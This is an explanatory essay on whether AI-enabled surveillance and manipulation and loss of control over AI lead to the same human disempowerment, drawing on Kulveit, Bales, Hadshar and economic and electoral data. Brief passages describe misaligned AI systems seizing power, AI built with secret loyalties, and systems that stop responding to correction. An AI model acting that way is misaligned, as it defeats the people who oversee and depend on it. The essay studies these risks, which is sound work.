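# Whether AI surveillance and manipulation and loss of control over AI end in the same human disempowerment

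## The two routes and what it means to lose power

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause people to lose power in two ways. A small group could use AI systems to watch, persuade and coerce everyone else. Or AI systems could begin to act in ways that people can no longer direct, correct or stop, which is called loss of control. Since 2025, some writers have also described a slower process, gradual disempowerment, in which human influence over the economy, culture and the state declines as AI takes over work that people used to do. People disagree about whether surveillance and manipulation lead to that same loss of influence, and whether loss of control does. Part of the dispute is about words, since "power", "disempowerment" and "converge" each have more than one meaning.

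### One example of each route

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a case of the surveillance-and-manipulation route in an interview with the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A head of state brings AI systems into the government and the army, and pushes developers to train them to be loyal to the head of state personally instead of to the constitution. Later, the head of state cancels the next election. This would once have needed the cooperation of many officials and soldiers, some of whom might have refused or talked to the press. In Hadshar's example, many of them have been replaced by AI systems that comply. The chief executive of an AI company might also have a secret loyalty built into systems that the government later buys. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adds ways such a ruler could keep the public in check, including mass surveillance,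 targeted repression of opponents and control over the AI-mediated channels through which people learn about the world.

The loss-of-control route can be much less dramatic, with nobody seizing power. 80,000 Hours' problem profile *Gradual disempowerment* describes government officials who come to rely on AI systems to run key services, then find they do not understand the systems well enough to change what they do. It also describes a company board that tries to overrule its AI's advice and sees the share price fall because the AI had the better strategy. Loss of control can take a more dramatic form too, AI takeover, in which misaligned systems (ones that do not do what the people they are meant to serve want) seize power for themselves. In ASIS International's summary, the International AI Safety Report 2026 covers both forms by describing loss of control as at least one AI system operating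 beyond anyone's control.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the slower process "gradual disempowerment" in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that even incremental improvements in AI can undermine human influence over the economy, culture and nation-states, because AI replaces the human labour and thinking on which these systems have so far relied. On their account, this can happen without machines rebelling or people plotting. Firms and governments adopt AI because it gives them an advantage, their competitors follow, and as institutions come to need people less, they also serve them less. In the extreme case, all of humanity permanently loses its influence, and extinction could follow. The idea has since reached a general audience through coverage such as CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (October 2026). *Why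 do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises this scenario and a related one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, points out that such accounts assume, openly or not, that AI progress will continue uninterrupted.

### Power over others and power to act

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "power", and Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, builds a vocabulary of disempowerment on the distinction. One person has "power over" another to the extent that they can get the other to do things the other would not otherwise do. "Power-to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Someone with money, health and an education has plenty of power-to, whether or not anybody takes orders from them.

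Power over others is often harmless. Bales borrows from the philosopher Amy Allen the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players consent, and the coach uses the authority to improve their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Power over people can disempower them when it is illegitimate. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but thinks one factor is whether its holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without regard to those interests.

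One agent can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and the cured patients can do more too. Illegitimate power over others is different, because nobody can dominate without someone being dominated. Bales points out that the usual argument for expecting AI systems to gain power concerns power-to: money, technology and other resources help with almost any goal. Concluding that humans would be disempowered requires a further step, for instance that the systems take resources people needed, or use their new resources to gain power over people. Likewise, when a company or a government grows more capable with the help of AI, that gain alone does not show that anyone else has lost power.

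Bales then names three ways in which people can be disempowered.

*Domination* is being under someone's illegitimate power. A migrant worker whose employer keeps the worker's passport is in this position. Even if the employer is kind and never makes a threat, the worker has to stay on good terms with him. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that the ability to control someone is enough for domination, even if it is never used. Bales describes this view without taking sides. He thinks people would plausibly be dominated in this weaker sense if AI systems became as powerful as takeover scenarios suppose, so he focuses on whether such systems would actively use their power.

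*Incapacitation* is losing the capacity to build a good life, which means getting food and shelter, forming social ties and doing things that seem worth doing. If a factory upstream poisons a fishing village's river, for example, the villagers can no longer live as they did, even though the factory's owners give them no orders and bear them no ill will.

Bales uses *disenfranchisement* to mean the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. On a small scale, this resembles living in a comfortable care home where residents have warm rooms, good food and regular visitors, but no say in how the home is run or whether the owner sells it. In ordinary speech, people are disenfranchised when they lose the vote, but Bales applies the word to the species as a whole. He says explicitly that humanity keeps its influence even if that influence flows from the whims of a single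 dictator. A world ruler who abolished every election would therefore leave almost everyone without a say, but would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense.

These conditions can occur separately. Bales imagines a future in which people keep a flourishing society on Earth and most of the planet's resources, while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the Milky Way. Humanity is largely disenfranchised but not at all incapacitated. He concedes that some readers would not call this disempowerment, and he leaves the question partly open because he thinks the choice of word depends on how bad one considers the situation.

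Bales wrote his definitions for AI takeover. At the start of the paper, he sets aside the possibilities that a group of humans uses AI to seize power and that AI makes the world too complex for people to understand and shape. A comparison of the two routes that applies his terms to surveillance states or to gradual disempowerment therefore extends them beyond their original scope.

Stead and Hobbs start with humans gaining power through AI and use a broader notion of power, adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. They define it as an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others", which includes both power to act and power over people. Disempowerment, in a similarly broad sense, is the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. They define extreme AI-driven power concentration by three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small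 group to acquire power, that power severely disempowers a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Other writers call this last condition lock-in. This definition differs importantly from disenfranchisement, which concerns humanity as a whole rather than a majority.

### Who ends up with power, and how

Hadshar compares scenarios using a two-by-two grid in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of research notes from 2025 that grew out of exchanges with Nora Ammann, one of Kulveit's co-authors. One axis separates scenarios by whether humans or AI systems end up holding power. The other separates deliberate power-seeking from what Hadshar calls emergent dynamics, meaning processes that nobody planned. The examples in the cells below are illustrations.

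| | Humans end up with power | AI systems end up with power |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate seizure** | AI-enabled coup: a general takes over the state with AI forces that obey him | AI takeover: misaligned systems seize power for themselves |
| **Unplanned process** | Automation makes a few owners of AI so rich that governments come to depend on them | Firms and states hand decisions to AI systems until people no longer steer them |

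Hadshar regards both axes as spectrums and sees little use in drawing strict lines between the cells, since most scenarios will contain some of each. A fictional story in *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile Hadshar also wrote for 80,000 Hours, shows why. The US government, afraid of falling behind China, puts all American AI development under a single council. A company called Apex AI uses its technical lead to get three of the nine seats, and it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2035, AI systems from Apex and a second company draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options. Through thousands of small nudges, every major decision comes to match what the executives want. The story is hard to place in one cell because executives benefit, but AI systems make most of the day-to-day decisions. The council also came out of an international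 race that nobody designed for Apex's benefit, though the executives then made deliberate use of it.

The vertical axis shows whether anyone planned the change, not how fast it happens. Hadshar thinks the presence or absence of a plan matters more than speed, and gives two simplified examples. In the first, a cabal of politicians follows a ten-year plan to turn a democracy into a dictatorship and then seize power over the rest of the world, which would be slow but planned. In the second, extremely persuasive AI systems arrive before any defence against them, and rival companies deploy them because any company that held back would fall behind. Within a few months, most people could lose the ability to act in their own interests, without anyone having intended it.

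A commenter on the notes objected that every system that survives seeks power in some sense, so the axis must really be one of time. Hadshar replied that a case belongs near the deliberate end if imagining some actor consciously trying to concentrate power is a good model of events. She granted that speed and intent tend to go together and that a better concept may exist. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy of AI risks, makes a similar distinction, listing intent separately from the shape a risk takes as it unfolds. It classes gradual loss of control as unintentional. It also classes it as non-linear, because small disruptions weaken society until some critical event sets off a catastrophe. A gradual loss of control may therefore end abruptly.

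Hadshar's reservation about the grid is that it treats every outcome as power concentration, in which a small number of actors, human or AI, hold most of the power. The outcome could instead be a power shift, in which power stays spread over many actors but none of them is human any longer. Power would be concentrated if one company's AI systems ran the world economy. It would have shifted without becoming concentrated if ten thousand firms, courts and ministries were each run by their own AI systems and none could dominate the rest. AI takeover and gradual disempowerment could each lead to either outcome, and Hadshar claims no firm view on which outcome is more likely.

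### What "converge" can mean

The claim that the two routes converge can mean that they share a cause, that one leads into the other, or that both end in the same state. Hypothetical cases show that each of these can be true while the other two are false.

The two routes can share a cause and still end differently. For example, two countries might replace their soldiers, police and civil servants with AI. In one, a general takes command of the machines, which obey him, and rules by constant surveillance. In the other, competing ministries hand over decisions until no official can change what the systems do. Automation led to both outcomes, but neither turned into the other, and only the first country still has someone who could reverse its policies.

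One route can also lead into the other without the two sharing a cause or an outcome. Suppose a badly trained AI system escapes its operators' control and shuts down a national power grid. An ambitious minister uses the emergency to switch the system off, suspend parliament and put every citizen under surveillance, with AI tools that work exactly as ordered. Loss of control has led to coercion by a few people, but the coercion was caused by the minister's ambition rather than by the training fault that let the system escape. The country is also now under human rule, which it would not have been if the runaway system had not been stopped.

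Two imagined cities show how both routes could lead to the same end state. In one, a clique watches everybody through AI systems that obey it, and keeps the residents fed, housed and quiet. In the other, AI systems with a faulty goal have stopped responding to correction, and they keep the residents fed and housed but give them no say. Although the cities have different histories, an ordinary resident would struggle to tell them apart. The outcome is therefore the same for most people, but not for humanity as a whole, because the clique in the first city still holds power. Extinction is the clearest case of an outcome that is the same for both groups, since a war fought with obedient AI weapons and a takeover by misaligned systems could each leave nobody alive.

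80,000 Hours links the two routes mainly through their causes. In a note to its profile of power concentration, it says that the same emergent dynamics that could gradually disempower all humans could also disempower most of them and leave the remaining few with extremely concentrated power. It also says that some of what would allow misaligned AI systems to seize power would allow the people who control AI systems to do the same. It sees no clear line between human and AI power concentration, and does not find it obvious that one is much worse than the other. Still, it says that gradual disempowerment and AI-enabled power concentration overlap heavily but are not the same. Power concentration, as the profile defines it, includes sudden grabs by ambitious individuals and leaves some humans in power even in the extreme case, whereas gradual disempowerment can continue until no human has power.

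## Why institutions have needed people, and what AI labour changes

Governments and firms have always needed large numbers of people to work, pay taxes, fight and buy things. Gradual disempowerment is largely a prediction about what happens if AI ends that need. Kulveit and colleagues first circulated the argument in January 2025 and published a shorter version that July, as a position paper in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their case rests on history, economics and reasoning about incentives rather than on an experiment.

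### The argument in six steps

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that markets, governments and other large social systems mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees it. In a rich country, almost anyone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas keep a long supply chain running, mostly for their own benefit. The paper calls such systems "fairly aligned", but does not mean that they are just.

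People control these systems in two ways. Explicit control is deliberate, as when people vote, go on strike or boycott a company. Implicit control exists because the systems cannot run without human work and thought. A mine owner who wants coal next year has a reason to keep the miners alive and fit, even if no law requires it. The authors think people underrate implicit control because no society has ever lacked it.

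They argue that replacing human work with AI would therefore weaken both kinds of control. A mine owner who uses robots has no business reason to look after miners, and a miners' strike no longer stops coal production. A boycott also hurts less when the people who join it have little money to withhold.

AI could also worsen existing faults in markets and governments. Both already reward some things that harm people, and AI systems may be better than people at earning those rewards. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave the example of clickbait in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and producers know they are making it, but a producer who switches to long educational videos loses views. Giving every producer an obedient AI system would not change that incentive.

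The last two claims are about society as a whole. Because the economy, culture and the state depend on one another, a loss of human influence over one can spread to the others. If human influence declines in all three, the authors expect humanity to be disempowered, and in the worst case unable to feed or protect itself.

These claims do not all have equal support. Nobody disputes that firms and states depend on people today. It is harder to show that this dependence is the main reason they treat people well, since law, religion and political ideas also restrain the powerful. The final claim also holds only if AI replaces nearly all human work. If hospitals, power stations or armies still need a few million people who can't be replaced, those people can refuse to work.

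### An economy with less need for workers and customers

People currently take part in most transactions as both customers and workers. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that consumer spending is about 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and that about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Most people can buy things only because someone pays them to work. If AI systems do the work instead, their owners get the money. Households then lose their influence as workers and, unless someone redistributes the money, much of their influence as customers.

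Earlier machines did not have this effect because each took over a narrow task. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do and why. AI may learn to do both, which would leave displaced workers without a more complex job to move into.

Economists usually reply that there is always more useful work to do, and that comparative advantage should let people find some work at some wage even if machines are better at everything. Duvenaud partly accepts this, but answers that employing someone has costs besides the wage. Few firms would want to hire a twelve-year-old at a dollar an hour, even if the law allowed it, because the child would need supervision and make mistakes. Adults could end up in the same position relative to AI. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, agreed that this may take a long time, but expected that once offices and factories run at machine speed,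 adding a person would slow them down and introduce errors. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how capable AI must become before people are no longer worth hiring.

Firms have reasons to prefer AI besides the pressure to keep up with competitors. AI systems are cheap to copy, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also means following rules on minimum wages, safety and payroll taxes that have few equivalents for AI. Expectations can speed up the shift to AI. If medical students believe that AI will soon read every scan, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will then need AI because they cannot find enough radiologists.

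The paper describes a milder and a more severe result. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or even grow richer through shares, welfare payments or a universal basic income, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. Excellent growth figures could hide this change. Eventually, most economic activity might be building computers and running calculations that serve no human purpose. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop maintaining goods and infrastructure that only people use. Entertainment could still be almost free while food and housing became unaffordable.

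### Taxes, soldiers and judges

States have depended on people in more ways than firms have. They need workers to tax, officials to run the administration and soldiers to defend them. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence pushed rulers to govern more inclusively. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think the same pressure helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies within about two generations. Duvenaud makes the general point that life can only get so bad for people who are needed.

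Tax is the most direct link between a government's interests and its citizens' welfare. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' earnings collects more when those citizens are educated, healthy and free to start businesses. If most economic output comes from AI, the government has more reason to look after the data centres that run it than to look after schools.

The police, the army and the intelligence services restrain even dictators, because they consist of people. If a ruler harms soldiers' families, the soldiers may stage a coup or stand aside while someone else does. Individual officers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Automated forces would remove both dangers, and AI surveillance could help the government stop protests before they grow. The public would then lose revolution as a last resort, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as an important check on governments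 that no longer respond to votes.

Judges and civil servants matter for a similar reason. Laws take effect through people who interpret them and can decide that applying them strictly would be absurd or cruel. If AI systems draft the statutes, advise the ministers and decide the cases, people have less room for that discretion. The law may also become too complex for citizens to use without an AI system of their own.

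Governments have their own reasons to automate. They compete with other states and want cheaper administration, and an obedient AI system will not take bribes or build a rival power base. Duvenaud adds another reason. Citizens without jobs who live on a basic income can improve their position mainly by pressing the government for a larger payment, so many might become "full-time activists". Politics would grow more intense and unstable, and a government might try to reduce its citizens' influence over it just to keep functioning.

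As with the economy, people's loss of influence over the state could be relative or absolute. In the relative case, crime falls, services improve and elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and neither politicians nor voters can follow the reasoning. In the absolute case, the state treats people as a threat to manage, and they lose basic freedoms. Kulveit and colleagues usually write about all of humanity losing influence, but much of what they say about the state would apply equally if a small ruling group kept control and most people lost theirs.

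### When a ruler concedes: an illustration

A small calculation shows how automation and surveillance can both weaken the public's hold over a ruler. The numbers are invented. Suppose the public demands something, such as a free election, and threatens to stop working and paying taxes. The ruler gives in when the expected loss from refusing is greater than the cost of conceding:

share of revenue that depends on people × chance that mass refusal succeeds × total revenue > cost of conceding

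Suppose a ruler's total revenue is 100 and conceding would cost 10. If 60% of revenue depends on people and mass refusal has a 30% chance of success, the expected loss from not conceding is 0.6 × 0.3 × 100 = 18. That is more than 10, so the ruler concedes.

| Situation | Share that depends on people | Chance of success | Expected loss | Does the ruler concede? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.3 | 18 | Yes |
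| Heavy automation | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6 | No |
| Heavy surveillance | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | No |
| Some automation | 0.45 | 0.3 | 13.5 | Yes |
| Some surveillance | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12 | Yes |
| Some of both | 0.45 | 0.2 | 9 | No |

Heavy automation and heavy surveillance have exactly the same effect here, though automation makes people less necessary and surveillance makes it harder for them to act together. In the last three rows, the public keeps enough leverage under moderate automation or moderate surveillance alone, but not under both. A country could therefore lose its protection against a ruler without either change looking alarming by itself.

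Total revenue matters as well. If heavy automation tripled revenue to 300, the expected loss would be 0.2 × 0.3 × 300 = 18, as at the start, and the ruler would still concede if the cost of doing so stayed at 10. People's leverage here depends on the amount they can withhold, so it need not fall when their share of income does. But the public might demand more from a richer state, which would raise the cost of conceding.

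The calculation leaves out a great deal. It assumes a single ruler who cares only about revenue, whereas real rulers also fear prison, death and defeat by foreign rivals. It omits elections, courts and moral conviction, any of which can make a government give way without a threat. It includes soldiers only through their effect on the chance of success, although their refusal to obey can bring down a ruler whose finances are sound. It treats the share people can withhold and their chance of success as independent, but mass unemployment might give people both less to withhold and more time to organise. It also assumes that the AI systems do exactly what the ruler wants, so it shows how most people could lose influence to a few, but not whether those few would keep control of the systems.

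### How far the comparison with oil states holds

Some governments already depend little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a "rentier state" if it lives mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on its people. Kulveit and colleagues cite research on such states to support their argument. When governments do not tax, citizens take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Some writers call the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that can leave resource-rich countries worse governed or poorer than others.

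Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) draw the same parallel in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* to support a tax on the use of AI models. They name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as states that earn most of their income from oil while most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich countries with extensive public services. These two countries weaken the claim that governments neglect people they do not need, but they fit the idea of relative disempowerment, because many Gulf citizens live comfortably and have little say in how their country is run.

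Oil wealth does not always have this effect. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil in the North Sea, and it has remained one. Most rich countries that will automate their economies also already have working elections and courts. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment partly by noting that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those rights have lasted because states also needed the people who held them. Norway's government still needs Norwegians as nurses, engineers, soldiers and taxpayers, so its example does not show whether those rights would last without that need.

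We may underestimate the danger if we judge it by oil states. Oil money can pay soldiers but cannot replace them, so even the richest oil monarch has to keep enough armed men loyal. A government with automated police and troops would not have to. No oil state has been in that position, so the comparison is most useful for understanding what happens when a government no longer depends on taxes, and least useful for understanding what happens when it no longer depends on human soldiers.

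The comparison also depends on the government getting the money. Oil lies under a country's own territory, and the state often owns it. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) points out that tax makes up about a third of what it costs to employ a worker. When an AI agent does the same job, that value turns into profits or capital gains, which governments tax far less and which may go to owners abroad. Irwin and colleagues add that multinational technology firms already move ownership of software and other intangible assets to low-tax countries.

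They also quote a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, 1 − α is labour's share, and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to the tax. If ε is 1, for example, and labour receives 60% of income, the ceiling is 0.6 / 1.6, or 37.5% of GDP. If labour receives 20%, the ceiling falls to 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17%.

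A country that is home to the leading AI companies and manages to tax them could resemble an oil exporter. A country that rents its AI from abroad could lose taxes on wages and gain little in return. Its government would be poorer and might have to bargain with foreign companies for revenue and services. Most people could lose influence in both countries, but only the first government would gain the independence from its citizens that the term "rentier state" describes.

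### How losses in one system spread to the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let a healthy part of society correct an unhealthy one can carry harmful influence just as easily. Governments regulate companies, and public opinion can force governments to change course, but for decades the tobacco industry used its money to shape both public policy and attitudes to smoking. A state can likewise seize property and control the news to make the seizure look legitimate.

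The authors expect companies to profit from replacing workers with AI and to spend some of the profit lobbying for rules that favour further replacement, which makes them richer still. Culture can become part of the same loop if AI systems come to produce and select much of what people read and watch. Attempts to fix one system can increase people's dependence on another. People who live on state payments, for example, depend on the state continuing to support them. Ordinary motives can drive these loops. A firm may rely more on AI to cut costs, a ministry to make faster decisions, and a lonely person to have a patient companion.

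*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a version of these loops after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Institutions in the model spend on dramatic crises and neglect slow problems, so they lose the experts who work on prevention. With fewer experts, they hand more decisions to AI, which further weakens their own judgement. Eventually they can no longer revise the values built into the AI systems they use. Without countermeasures, human capacity in the simulation falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. With standard safeguards, such as procedures for contesting decisions, this takes 25 to 35 years.

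Sahoo chose the equations that produced those figures, and there is no historical data on institutions handing decisions to AGI to check them against. The simulation shows that the loops can lead to an irreversible loss if they are strong enough and nothing counteracts them. It does not show how strong they are in real institutions or whether anything would counteract them.

### What the economic data show so far

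The obvious figure to watch is workers' share of national income. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that labour's share of US GDP had stayed at around 60% for over a century. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), wages and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That share is on track to be below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929.

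The difference between the two numbers does not measure the effect of AI, because the 49.6% counts only employees' pay and benefits, while broader measures also count part of what self-employed people earn. A third measure allows a fairer comparison over time. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), it stayed between roughly 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives its latest value. Labour's share has therefore fallen substantially on a consistent definition, but the fall began long before AI could do office work.

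Economists have proposed several other causes of the falling labour share. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) lists changes in market structure and the declining bargaining power of unions among them. It also argues that wages can rise while the labour share falls. In its model of a competitive economy, wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends on the amount of capital per worker. When the actual share is above that level, more automation lowers the share and raises wages. The paper estimates that this is the case in the United States, where more automation would therefore raise average wages. It also says that inequality would grow, and that concentrated wealth could bring political risks like those of the resource curse.

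That combination looks very much like relative disempowerment, in which people earn more while their share of the economy shrinks. Rising wages would not reassure Kulveit and colleagues either, because in their paper's simplified model, wages rise early in automation and then collapse shortly before it is complete. This makes their theory hard to test early, since it is compatible with both rising and falling wages.

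There is still little direct evidence that AI has replaced workers on a large scale. In a speech in November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said there had been "relatively little displacement" so far and some evidence of AI adding jobs. He also saw signs that AI was replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors. He thinks much depends on competition. If AI becomes cheap and widely available, as the internet did, small businesses could share the gains, but if a handful of companies dominate, more income will go to their owners and labour's share will keep falling.

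Labour's share measures who gets paid, which is only loosely related to who decides. A pensioner with a large portfolio may receive no wages and still have a vote and a say at shareholders' meetings, while a well-paid manager may simply approve whatever an AI system recommends. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose other indicators:

- In the economy, they would measure the share of GDP produced by AI separately from labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make and the amount of money such systems spend without supervision.
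- In politics, they would track how complex legislation becomes, how much courts, policymakers and security forces use AI, and how far elections and other democratic procedures still change what governments do.
- In culture, they would track how much widely consumed content comes from AI and how common close relationships between people and AI systems become.
- Across all three, they would look for early signs of feedback loops, such as AI systems taking part in lobbying or financial regulation.

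Several of these would be hard to measure. When a law firm uses AI to draft a contract and a lawyer spends ten minutes checking it, someone has to decide how much of the fee to credit to each. The same problem affects corporate decisions, since a board that always follows its AI adviser still holds a formal vote. The paper acknowledges that researchers need better ways to distinguish AI that helps people act from AI that displaces their influence, and that nobody knows when the loss of influence becomes critical.

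### Would people push back?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the theory leaves out how people react. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that Kulveit and colleagues use only positive feedback, in which each change reinforces the next, and leave out negative feedback, which would slow or reverse the process. He thinks the theory therefore treats people as onlookers while technology determines what happens to society.

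Jedlička expects organised conflict over AI. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, screenwriters have gone on strike over the use of AI, and other opponents have tried hunger strikes or fed corrupted data to AI models. He notes that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. He imagines society splitting between people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and people who have lost work or autonomy to AI.

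He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger labour protections than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party can restrict technology that threatens its control. Even a forecast of disempowerment could help prevent it if enough people believe it and act. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which such anticipation becomes powerful enough to redirect AI development.

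The US midterm elections of November 2026 provide some evidence for him. Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded pro-AI campaign groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), a Republican senator in South Carolina who had received $4.5 million from AI interests lost her seat to a challenger who attacked her over data centres.

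These results count against any simple version of the claim that economic power turns into political power. They are weaker evidence that voters rejected AI. A Republican pollster quoted by Mills said AI ranked last among the issues that drove votes, at 1%. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published had records in favour of AI, but Republicans were generally more supportive of data centres than Democrats, so any swing against the party would have removed many supporters. Voters were also deciding about buildings near their homes. A county can reject a data centre while its employers and its own offices hand more work to AI systems that run elsewhere.

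Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection that people would notice and resist. They think restrictions on AI would be costly, and that the more a restriction costs, the harder firms will try to get around it. Likewise, if some countries give up part of AI's economic benefit to protect human influence, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least influence. Duvenaud adds that people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as with the First World War, and that efforts to avoid a conflict can make it more likely.

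He calls good AI advice the biggest reason for hope, because AI systems loyal to ordinary users could warn them early and help them organise. But he doubts governments would allow this. A state that reasonably forbids AI systems to help with bombs might also forbid them to help plan an effective protest, and keep unrestricted systems for itself. He does not claim to know whether better coordination would outweigh stronger competitive pressure.

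Jedlička is therefore not quite right to say that the authors consider only reinforcing feedback. They discuss checks between institutions, propose ways to strengthen human influence and believe intervention is still possible. But they do not explain who would resist, how resistance movements grow or when they succeed. Jedlička shows that this gap matters, and his criticism is strongest against the idea of a smooth, uniform decline across the world. He does not show that resistance would succeed, and he accepts that governments could suppress a revolt and come out stronger, and that the decline might continue for a long time before any unrest began.

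His historical examples also support the other side. Machine-breaking did not stop mechanisation. Irwin and colleagues describe how British wages stagnated between about 1790 and 1830 while output per worker rose, a period that economists call Engels' Pause. Workers later found jobs in the new factories. To explain when such gains reach ordinary people, Irwin and colleagues cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that technology brings broad prosperity only if it makes workers more productive and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share. Factory workers could strike because factories needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that source of power.

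The timing of resistance may therefore matter more than whether it happens. In the ruler's calculation, organised opposition raises the chance that mass refusal succeeds, while automation reduces what people can withhold. American voters in 2026 still did most of the country's work and could remove their representatives, so their success is weak evidence of what people could achieve after losing that leverage. It does show that people can organise against AI companies while they still have it, which makes a slow decline without serious opposition less likely than Kulveit and colleagues' account suggests.

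## Surveillance and enforcement run by a few people

Surveillance weakens the public's leverage because it lets a government find organisers before they have gathered enough people to matter. In the past, people had to read the letters, follow the suspects and keep the files, which took a great deal of labour. When data collection became automatic, analysis became the bottleneck. *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes how the US National Security Agency's mass collection programme, which Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, cost billions of dollars and gathered more than the agency could analyse. The one success the agency could show was catching an $8,500 donation to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabab. Ball, who reported on the leaks for the *Guardian*, thinks AI models can now do the reading that the analysts could not.

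### Linking records, faces and contacts

A government that wants to stop a protest early starts by linking scattered records. Clerks used to compare files from different offices by hand, but software can compare millions at once. In Ball's example, someone who uses an anonymous X account just once to log in to a delivery service has tied that account to their real name and perhaps their home address. US agencies can legally buy this kind of data. Matching goes wrong when two people share a name or an address is out of date, and it finds little on people who pay cash and keep their accounts separate.

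The government also has to put names to faces. Police officers once relied on memory or leafed through photographs, but facial recognition compares a camera image with a whole database. Moscow's metro surveillance system identified the activist Nikolay Glukhin this way after he demonstrated alone in 2019. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) think such systems work well when the state already has a suspect and a picture. They work less well on a crowd that does not want to be seen. Protesters in Hong Kong, for example, used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against the cameras.

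Once secret police have names, they can look for contacts. They traditionally mapped a movement with informers, who were slow to recruit and sometimes unreliable. Ball describes a hypothetical case in which the FBI runs hundreds of AI-operated accounts that post for months, earn trust and get into the private chat groups where people plan protests. Ball says all the technology for this exists. Contact maps miss people who organise by word of mouth, and they can't show why two people spoke, so an organiser's dentist may look as suspicious as a fellow organiser.

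### Predicting trouble and acting on it

Picking out future troublemakers from a whole population is much harder than recognising a known person. Police analysts could judge only a limited number of suspects, but a model can score everyone. Anastasopoulos and Lian show that when real threats are rare, even an accurate model flags mostly innocent people. Suppose 10 people in a city of a million are planning serious unrest, and a model correctly classifies 99% of planners and 99% of innocent people. It will flag almost all the planners, along with about 10,000 innocent people. The first row below is their example, and the other rows show the effect of greater accuracy.

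| Accuracy | Planners flagged | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | About 10 | About 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | About 10 | About 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 99.99% | About 10 | About 100 | 1 in 11 |

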